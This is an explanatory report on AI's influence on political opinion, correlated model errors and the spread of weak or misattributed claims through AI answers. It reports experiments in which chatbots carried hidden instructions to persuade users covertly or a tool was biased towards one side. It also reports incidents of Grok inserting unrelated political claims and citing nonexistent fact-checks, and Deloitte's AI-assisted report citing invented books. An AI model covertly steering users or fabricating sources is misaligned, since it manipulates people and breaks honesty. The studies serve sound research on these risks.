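GPT-4o's accounts written without political instructions made readers more liberal, on average, than Wikipedia's did. The difference was about half as large as the one produced by GPT-4o's deliberately liberal accounts. It was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o's accounts, rather than Wikipedia's, were biased, because nobody can say which average opinion about strikes is correct.

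Summaries like these may also teach people more. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than those who read expert-written blog posts or Wikipedia articles. A reader could therefore become both better informed and slightly more liberal, but a test of factual knowledge would detect only the gain in knowledge.

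The largest shift came from an autocomplete tool. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. When a participant typed "In my view", for example, the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

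On a five-point scale, people who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. This was true even of those who accepted none of its suggestions. They weren't a random group, so their result is less certain than the overall one, but it makes sense because people have to read a suggestion, and so see its argument, before they can reject it. About three-quarters of the people who used the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. They were still very susceptible even with a disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots. Naaman now writes down some thoughts unaided before asking AI for help.

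### Learning about politics

Fisher and Naaman built the slant into their tools, but Luettgau and colleagues gave British residents ordinary chatbots. People's political knowledge improved about as much with the chatbots as with a search engine, and the chatbot users finished a little sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8.

In the same trial, people who researched a topic moved towards progressive views on it, by 0.23 on the scale of the study's statistical model (interval 0.13 to 0.33). The shift was almost the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine (difference 0.02, interval −0.12 to 0.16). Without the search-engine group, the shift would probably have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

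In the follow-up trials by Luettgau and colleagues, with 1,711 people, hidden instructions telling the chatbot to be sycophantic or persuasive made no clear difference to what people learned (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). This is weaker evidence about persuasion than it seems, because the persuasive chatbot argued for randomly chosen sides. It may have pushed some people towards true statements and others towards false ones, and these effects would cancel out in the average, whereas a political campaign would push everyone the same way.

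The researchers also found no sign that chatbots made people more extreme than search engines did, but they counted only people who crossed from one side of the scale to the other, so they would have missed someone who went from mild to strong support. Repeating the comparison today would be difficult because search engines now put AI-generated summaries above their results.

### One open conversation or eight weeks of hints

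AI persuades most when it argues openly and at length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic instead.

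| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

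The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. So people can't be relied on to filter out bad information when a persuasive AI supplies a lot of it.

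Talking with the AI could also change how much people gave to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Still, many campaign messages don't have an effect that lasts for months, as this single 14-minute chat with an AI did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which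 leading models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

These participants had agreed to spend their time on a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted to know what would happen if a company quietly changed the instructions of a chatbot that people already used. They built their own service, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

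- One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- In another, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The last group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes-or-no vote. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and one open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

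One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. But more exposure didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The third of participants whose habits offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet their views shifted no further. The arguments were also brief. When the chatbot brought up basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

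The tenfold difference between the two effects partly reflects timing. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, by which time some of the hints were weeks old. Among people who'd had an opening for a hint in the previous 24 hours, the hints' effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. These people weren't a random group, but the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that the open conversation's effect would also have shrunk over time.

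Several of these experiments used five-point scales, which allows a rough comparison, though their questions and participants differed.

| What people experienced | Shift on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments | 0.05 |
| Two ordinary GPT-4o history summaries | 0.10 |
| Two deliberately liberal summaries | 0.21 |
| One essay written with biased autocomplete | Almost 0.5 |
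| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.49 |

The effect is larger when people are focused on the issue itself, which they usually aren't in everyday use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If half of all voters used a chatbot with hidden instructions and it changed the votes of 1% of them, overall support would move by half a point. That is enough to reverse a referendum that would have ended 50.2% to 49.8%. But the 1% estimate is so uncertain that the true effect on votes could be zero.

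A company that wanted more influence would have to raise politics more often, and users would probably notice. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and the episode soon made the news. Even in the experiment, where the hints were restrained, participants who received them rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

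Suspicion of bias can also make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT, after warning some of them that it had learned from sources that favored the opposing party. Those who were warned were persuaded less. Naaman's disclaimer was far vaguer, which may be why it did so little. People seem to need to know which way the model is slanted.

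When rival campaigns use equally good AI, some of their effects should cancel out, but the effects of the developer's choices don't. If the most persuasive models generate arguments for one position and refuse to do so for another, every campaign that uses them faces the same restriction. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give the companies behind the models significant leverage, but they add that cheap persuasive AI could also help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals.

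### The same mistake a thousand times

Even an AI with no slant can make the public as a whole less accurate by making people's errors more alike. Suppose *N* people estimate what percentage of their city's budget goes to the police. Each person's error has a typical size (standard deviation) of *s* percentage points, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

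To find the variance of the average estimate, add up the *N* individual variances, each *s*², and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances between different people, each *rs*², and divide by *N*²:

[*Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*²] / *N*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

The typical error of the average is the square root of this. As more people join, (1 − *r*)/*N* shrinks towards zero, but *r* stays where it is. The typical error can therefore never fall below *s*√*r*, however large the crowd. With *s* = 10 and *N* = 1,000, a little correlation does a lot of damage:

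| Correlation between errors (*r*) | Typical error of the average | Independent people who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

A chatbot can produce such a correlation while helping everyone who uses it. Suppose the thousand people start with independent errors of about 10 points, and each moves a third of the way towards the same chatbot's estimate, which has a typical error of 6. Two-thirds of a person's own error remains, plus a third of the chatbot's, so the typical individual error falls to

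√(6.7² + 2²) ≈ 7 points.

Averaging all thousand estimates nearly cancels the personal errors, but the 2-point error that everyone got from the chatbot remains. The typical error of the average rises about sixfold, from 0.3 to 2 points, even though each resident's own estimate has become about 3 points more accurate.

This matters most where an institution combines many people's judgements, as in an election, a jury or a survey of experts. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) made a similar argument about organizations that score applicants. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes it, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each organization but leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would, because the organizations' failures coincide.

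The example overstates the chatbot's harm in one respect, because it assumes that people's errors were independent before they used it. Residents of the same city already read the same newspapers and get the same search results. If they moved from one dominant newspaper to several chatbots that made different mistakes, *r* could fall. The effect therefore depends on whether AI answers are more alike than the sources they replace.

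### How alike are the models?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of the same model traded on the answers to yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% a single copy got alone. People who ask the same chatbot a question are likely to share its errors in much the same way.

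Models from rival companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that the models share much of their training data and that tuning on human ratings pushes them towards similar behaviour.

Those correlations are less striking than they look, because all the forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. The error in a forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since each would be 50 points too low whenever the event happened and 50 too high whenever it didn't. Human forecasters' errors would be correlated for the same reason. Some of the answers may also have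 been in the models' training data, which would make their forecasts agree. To show that AI makes forecasts more alike, researchers would need to compare these correlations with those among people answering the same questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that models agree "too much" only relative to a baseline that the researcher has to choose. If two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, you would expect them to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. But if half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each has an independent 60% chance on every hard one, they still score 80% but agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra 8 points come from the difference in difficulty between questions, not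 from anything the models have in common.

The same problem affects the best-known evidence on open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 responses per request from each model. A program scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, and some shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

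Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study used responses to unrelated requests as its baseline. Two descriptions of phone cases will resemble each other more than a description of phone cases resembles a poem. A fairer baseline is pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas. Of those pairs, 20% to 32% passed a similarity score of 0.8, which the original study treated as high. The original study's pairs passed it two or three times as often, so some of the similarity it found is real.

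The river result also held up to the criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of them used a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt alone made models' answers more diverse. Neither study asked people for metaphors. Many people would choose a river too, so without their answers we can't tell whether the models narrowed the range of metaphors or picked up an already narrow range from people.

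*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) instead compares models' output with their training data, and finds that the output is less diverse on text and coding tasks. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers couldn't examine the full training sets. But the result fits the temperature arithmetic, since a program that favors likely words will make common answers even more common.

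Evidence is mixed on whether AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that short stories were more similar to one another when their writers could get ideas from a chatbot, though readers rated those stories as more creative on average. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues gave people a brainstorming task and showed them a mix of AI-generated ideas and other people's ideas. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied. The two set-ups were quite different, but AI will probably narrow the range of a group's writing if it gives everyone much the same suggestion, and may broaden it if it adds suggestions nobody else had.

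### Can opinions become locked in?

Models learn from what people write, people learn from models, and later models learn from what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this loop will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs. The laboratory experiment with sad faces showed that a bias can pass from people to a network and on to new people, but the experiment ran for only one round. Lock-in would require the bias to last or grow over many rounds.

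A little algebra shows what that would take. Suppose the public has a bias of *b* and the next model makes it *a* times as large. People move a share *w* of the way towards the model, and then other evidence, such as news reports or their own experience, removes a share *c* of the bias that results. After one round, the public's bias is

*b* × [1 + *w*(*a* − 1)] × (1 − *c*).

If a model enlarges biases by half (*a* = 1.5) and people move a tenth of the way towards its answers each round (*w* = 0.1), the bias grows by 5% per round and is about 63% larger after ten rounds if nothing corrects it. If other evidence removes a tenth of the bias each round, the bias shrinks by almost half after ten rounds. When the model is less biased than the public, as newer models are on many reasoning problems, *a* is below 1 and the loop reduces the bias without outside correction. The loop can therefore increase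 or reduce bias, depending on quantities that nobody has measured together for a real population.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* supports its claim with simulations and field data. The simulations use language models in place of people. They can show that beliefs lock in under certain rules, but not that real people behave the same way. The researchers choose those rules, including how readily the simulated people believe what they read, so in effect they choose *w* and *c*.

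The field data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After the release of some new GPT versions, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. This is better evidence than a simulation because real people wrote the messages. The drop fits the hypothesis, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also reports that diversity rose over time in some cases.

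Changes in who uses a chatbot, and for what, could explain the drops equally well. If a new version is much better at programming, for example, many programmers may start using it and fill the collection with similar requests, without anyone's beliefs changing. The measure also covers what people ask a chatbot to do, which may have little to do with what they think is true.

Opinions can become more accurate as they become less diverse. Opinions about whether smoking causes cancer became much less diverse in the twentieth century because most people accepted the evidence. In the experiment with 30 decisions, convergence also went together with better accuracy on the tasks that had correct answers.

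To test for lock-in directly, researchers would have to follow the same people through several generations of models, alongside similar people who don't use AI, and ask both groups questions with known answers. The best answer to some of these questions should change during the study, because a false belief is locked in only if people keep it after better evidence becomes available. Researchers can't determine this by measuring the diversity of people's messages.

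## How do weak or misattributed claims gain authority in public information?

A weak claim gains authority when people and programs pass it on without the details that would show how weak it is. A search summary may leave out a caveat, credit the wrong organization or link to a page that doesn't support the claim, and few readers open the link. If others then republish the claim, a later search may find several pages that all rely on one poor source. Audits have found many unsupported statements in AI answers, but chatbots also correct false claims, sometimes better than search engines do.

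### Forty patients and a swimming pool

Suppose a clinic asks 40 patients about a reopened public pool and posts a short note on its website. A resident then asks a chatbot whether the pool is safe.

| Step | Wording | What readers can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic posts its note | "In our survey of 40 patients, swimmers reported more rashes. We don't know whether the pool is the cause." | – |
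| A search program retrieves it | The same two sentences, without the rest of the site | Who runs the site, and which pages the search passed over |
| The model condenses it | "A survey found more rashes among swimmers, though the cause is unknown." | The survey covered only 40 patients |
| The doubt drops out | "The pool causes rashes." | Nobody knows the cause |
| The model credits a source | "According to the county health department, the pool causes rashes." | The clinic did the survey |
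| The model writes a fluent answer | "Yes, the county health department has confirmed that the pool causes rashes." | How likely the answer is to be right |
| A news site republishes it | "County: pool causes rashes" | The reporter relied on a chatbot |
| A later search finds both pages | "Several sources report that the pool causes rashes." | Every report goes back to one survey |

Nobody in this chain has to lie, and each version differs only a little from the one before.

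Repeating a claim makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that a local pool causes rashes, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report blaming the pool is three times as likely to appear if the pool does cause them. One report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Three independent reports would raise them to 27 to 4, or 87%. If all three repeat the same clinic survey, the right figure is still 43%, but the resident would have to trace each report to its source to know that.

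### Do the linked pages support the answer?

The best evidence on the early steps comes from audits of Google's AI Overviews. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American searches over 40 days in March and April. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The sites the overviews cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results, and nearly 30% of the cited sites weren't on that page.

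Health searches gave the opposite result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google in September using 3,611 questions from an OpenAI test whose marking criteria physicians had written. Google's AI overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on academic and government sites, and the pages they cited did worse on four of six credibility criteria, which included named authors, references and dates.

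Much of the difference probably comes from the search results the overviews were compared with. Google ranks health pages by strict standards, so health overviews are compared with better results than overviews on celebrity news or sport. The measures also differed, since Xu and colleagues rated whole sites and Agnoli and colleagues checked individual pages.

The AI company Oumi checked for The New York Times whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported the answers, using 4,326 searches with known answers, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

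| Audit | What the auditors checked | Share without full support |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 separate claims on trending topics | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements about health | About 43% |
| Oumi | Correct answers to factual questions | 56% |

These figures are less contradictory than they look, because some auditors counted unsupported claims and others counted answers containing at least one. If 11% of claims lack support and failures are independent, an answer with seven claims has a 1 − 0.89⁷, or about 56%, chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

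Estimates of unsupported claims also depend on the program that grades them. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier that Oumi built, and it tends to be too strict. It disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the humans saw support that it had missed. Agnoli and colleagues corrected their estimate for this. Oumi's own figure of 56% may be too high if the company used a similar program without a correction, and Google says Oumi's study has "serious holes". Some of the claims that Xu and colleagues counted as unsupported may also have had support in text that their software couldn't retrieve. The cited page contradicted only 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7%.

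Oumi's two rounds of testing of Google's AI Overviews show that accuracy can rise while support for correct answers falls. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates the tests to October and February. Between them, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, and the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reports. Together, these figures imply that answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%, so readers could confirm fewer of the correct answers.

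A link is a poor sign of accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was by the physicians' criteria. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the pages it cited.

Missing citations are also a problem because they leave readers with less to check. About a fifth of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation. Among overviews on high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, where a mistake could do the most harm, 17.6% cited nothing at all, compared with 6.4% of those on low-risk questions.

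The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points from the physicians' criteria, mainly because they left so much out. They scored 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it. An AI model marked the overviews, though it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The questions were long and difficult. Nobody marked the ordinary search results by the same criteria, so the audit can't show whether people would have learned more by reading those.

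People also cite carelessly. Hannes Jergas and Christopher Baethge (2015) pooled studies of medical journals and found that about a quarter of citations misrepresented the cited paper, roughly half of them seriously. Their update ten years later put the overall rate at about 17%. By comparison, 11% is unremarkable and 43% is bad, although the checkers all used different rules.

### A link that few people open

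Readers could catch many of these faults by opening the source, but AI summaries make them less likely to do so. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing user satisfaction. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The true figure may be lower, since people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible. The study of Google searchers mentioned earlier found that fewer than 1% clicked a link in an overview.

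A link can make an AI answer more believable even if the reader never opens it. As its title suggests, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on the news brands they cited. If so, citing a respected news brand makes a claim more believable whether or not the brand's journalists reported it.

The setting in which a claim appears may also give it authority. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that people take fluent writing as a sign of truth, especially inside a search engine or email program they already trust. Readers can see from a list of search results that sources disagree, but they may never learn this from a single answer that combines them. Bailey did not measure these effects, but the argument fits the experiments on longer explanations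 and friendlier chatbots.

### Credit to the wrong source

In June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France's own material where possible. Gemini presented a crude joke from a satirical radio segment as reporting, misquoted it, and linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of this. It also cited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credited "some media outlets" and pointed to an article behind a paywall, which would have blocked a reader trying to check the source.

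This example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. It is one of the largest international audits of its kind. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. They graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

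| | Share of answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

Gemini raised the average a great deal. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with about a third for the other three assistants. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and disputed judgements, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, and best on simple facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions the broadcasters added.

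The 45% figure has several limitations. Every question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Ordinary users seldom ask for this, and it may have encouraged strained attributions. The graders worked for those broadcasters and knew they were reading AI answers. The assistants have also changed since mid-2025, and they were already improving. In the BBC's set of answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one.

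The audit also had no human comparison, and newspapers make plenty of mistakes. Scott Maier (2005) sent stories from 14 American newspapers to people who had been sources for them, who found at least one error in 61% of the stories. BBC and EBU graders found some problem, large or small, in 81% of AI answers, but they were also looking for faults in sourcing and context. These figures don't show whether AI answers or newspapers are more accurate, but they do show that the right baseline for AI news is well above zero errors.

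AI systems can also attribute government notices to the wrong body. In *Why government information gets reassigned by AI*, a May 2026 commentary in Route Fifty, David Rau describes what may happen when a city, a county and a state all publish advice on the same subject. A person can see whose letterhead is on each notice. But if no notice states its jurisdiction in a form software can read, an AI system has to infer who is responsible, and it may favor the body that more pages mention. Even correct advice could then carry the wrong name, so residents wouldn't know whom to call or hold responsible. The system could also give a state's general rule in place of a town's more precise one.

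Rau calls this a default behavior of AI systems but gives no counts or specific cases, so it remains a plausible risk of unknown size. The news audit did measure similar faults, and the toolkit that BBC/EBU published alongside it lists misattributed syndicated stories, which one outlet writes and others reprint. Rau wants agencies to publish a structured record with each notice, stating who issued it, for what area and when. This would be easy to try, and an auditor could test it by asking chatbots the same local questions before and after agencies add the records.

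### Invented books on a government website

A claim gains authority when a respected institution publishes it. In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that enforces its rules for job seekers on benefits. Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that the report cited two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The citations were plausible because Crawford had published blog posts with similar titles and a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

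The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the complaint the department received, it cited the article to support a point about software design, when Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A reader who checked only whether the article existed would have missed this misuse. Newsday (2025) reports that the document also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The corrected version dropped more than a dozen false references, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*.

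Deloitte told the government that it had used generative AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyze computer code, but not for these tasks. The tasks sound clerical, which may be why nobody checked the results closely. The department asked Deloitte to return the final payment, A$97,587 of the A$440,000 total.

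Deloitte maintains that the corrections change none of its findings. That may be true, but readers could not use the original report's references to check. Until the department replaced the report in early October, any search program that found it would have found nonexistent books cited on a government website, a kind of source that language models tend to weight more heavily.

### An illness made up for the purpose

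Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a false claim to see how far it would spread. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

The papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up. Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini blamed it on blue light.

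Osmanovic Thunström attributes this mainly to the web pages that developers use for training, but the dates suggest a quicker route. The preprint server posted one of the papers, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 6 May, after those answers, and a few weeks is very little time for new pages to get into a trained model. Copilot and Gemini probably found the blog posts, or the other paper, through a live search. If so, a couple of posts on a subject that nobody else had written about were enough, even without the scientific format.

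People then made the claim stronger. A peer-reviewed journal article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The citation gave an author, a title and a year, but not the warnings inside the preprint. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said the journal article made the illness look more real to chatbots, but gave no measurements. The preprint server withdrew the paper in April 2026, almost two years after posting it.

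When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms of bixonimania, the invented condition, without naming it, the chatbots first suggested real conditions, such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after ruling those out, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots often diagnosed people with it. The risk is greatest for rare terms, where no accurate page exists to counter the false one.

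AI chatbots can also give unvetted claims authority. In October 2025, Grok wrongly dated genuine new crowd footage to 2017. According to ThatsNonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, Grok cited "multiple fact-checks" that didn't exist and a Community Note, one of the short corrections that volunteers write for posts on X. The note was only a proposal that had passed none of the usual checks and gave no evidence for the date, but Grok presented it as an established correction. Grok gave the right year two days later, after the wrong one had spread.

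### Grok and the fact-checkers

Errors like this don't show how reliable Grok is overall, so researchers have compared its verdicts with those of professionals. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* used 100 posts and found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity agreed with them 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. A later version used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. According to Wack and Warren, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time in that version, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

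On those posts, Grok agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did, though 188 posts are too few to exclude a gap of several points. This doesn't mean Grok was right 58% of the time, because nobody independently established the correct answers. The low agreement between professionals also shows how many posts on X mix truth with exaggeration, which a single confident verdict from anyone will hide.

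Verdicts also depend on which bot people ask. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other called it false.

Grok seems least reliable when news is breaking and claims depend on images. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found inaccurate and conflicting answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) studied a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok sometimes missed manipulated images, but other replies were accurate and directed people to professional fact-checks. Because the study included only replies that mentioned Factnameh, it can't establish Grok's overall error rate.

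Grok has a large advantage over Community Notes in speed and coverage. Wack and Warren found that Grok typically answered within a minute, while visible notes typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a visible note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that had one.

Grok also tells people when a claim they doubt is true, which other systems rarely do. Of the posts that received a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Professional fact-checkers reach that verdict in about 8% of their published checks, because they mostly choose false claims to examine. Community Notes can't display a note that confirms a post, whatever the note's quality. People who see only debunkings may come to doubt true claims too.

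Confirmation helps only if it is correct. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of Grok's verdicts. Excluding claims Perplexity couldn't settle, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. This is only partly reassuring, because two bots that search the same web can make the same mistake.

Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system, may shrink if people ask Grok instead of writing notes. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a substantial fall in proposed notes after Grok's arrival, but doesn't establish that Grok caused it. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity with the trend from the three months before and also found declines in notes, ratings and contributors. Grok would then have less evidence for its own answers, which draw on the notes.

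### When AI corrects the record

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in the early version of the Grok study, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. When participants were told which bot had written the check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity, so naming the source of a correction can limit who accepts it.

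By contrast, the older experiment in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, even though the chatbot identified most of the false ones. Both results make sense if people follow the verdicts they see, because their accuracy then depends on the model's mistakes and on how it words uncertain verdicts.

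Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that professionals had already rated on a six-point scale. The models struggled to predict the ratings, but did better when researchers gave them selected evidence. The choice of source pages may therefore matter more than the wording of the final answer.

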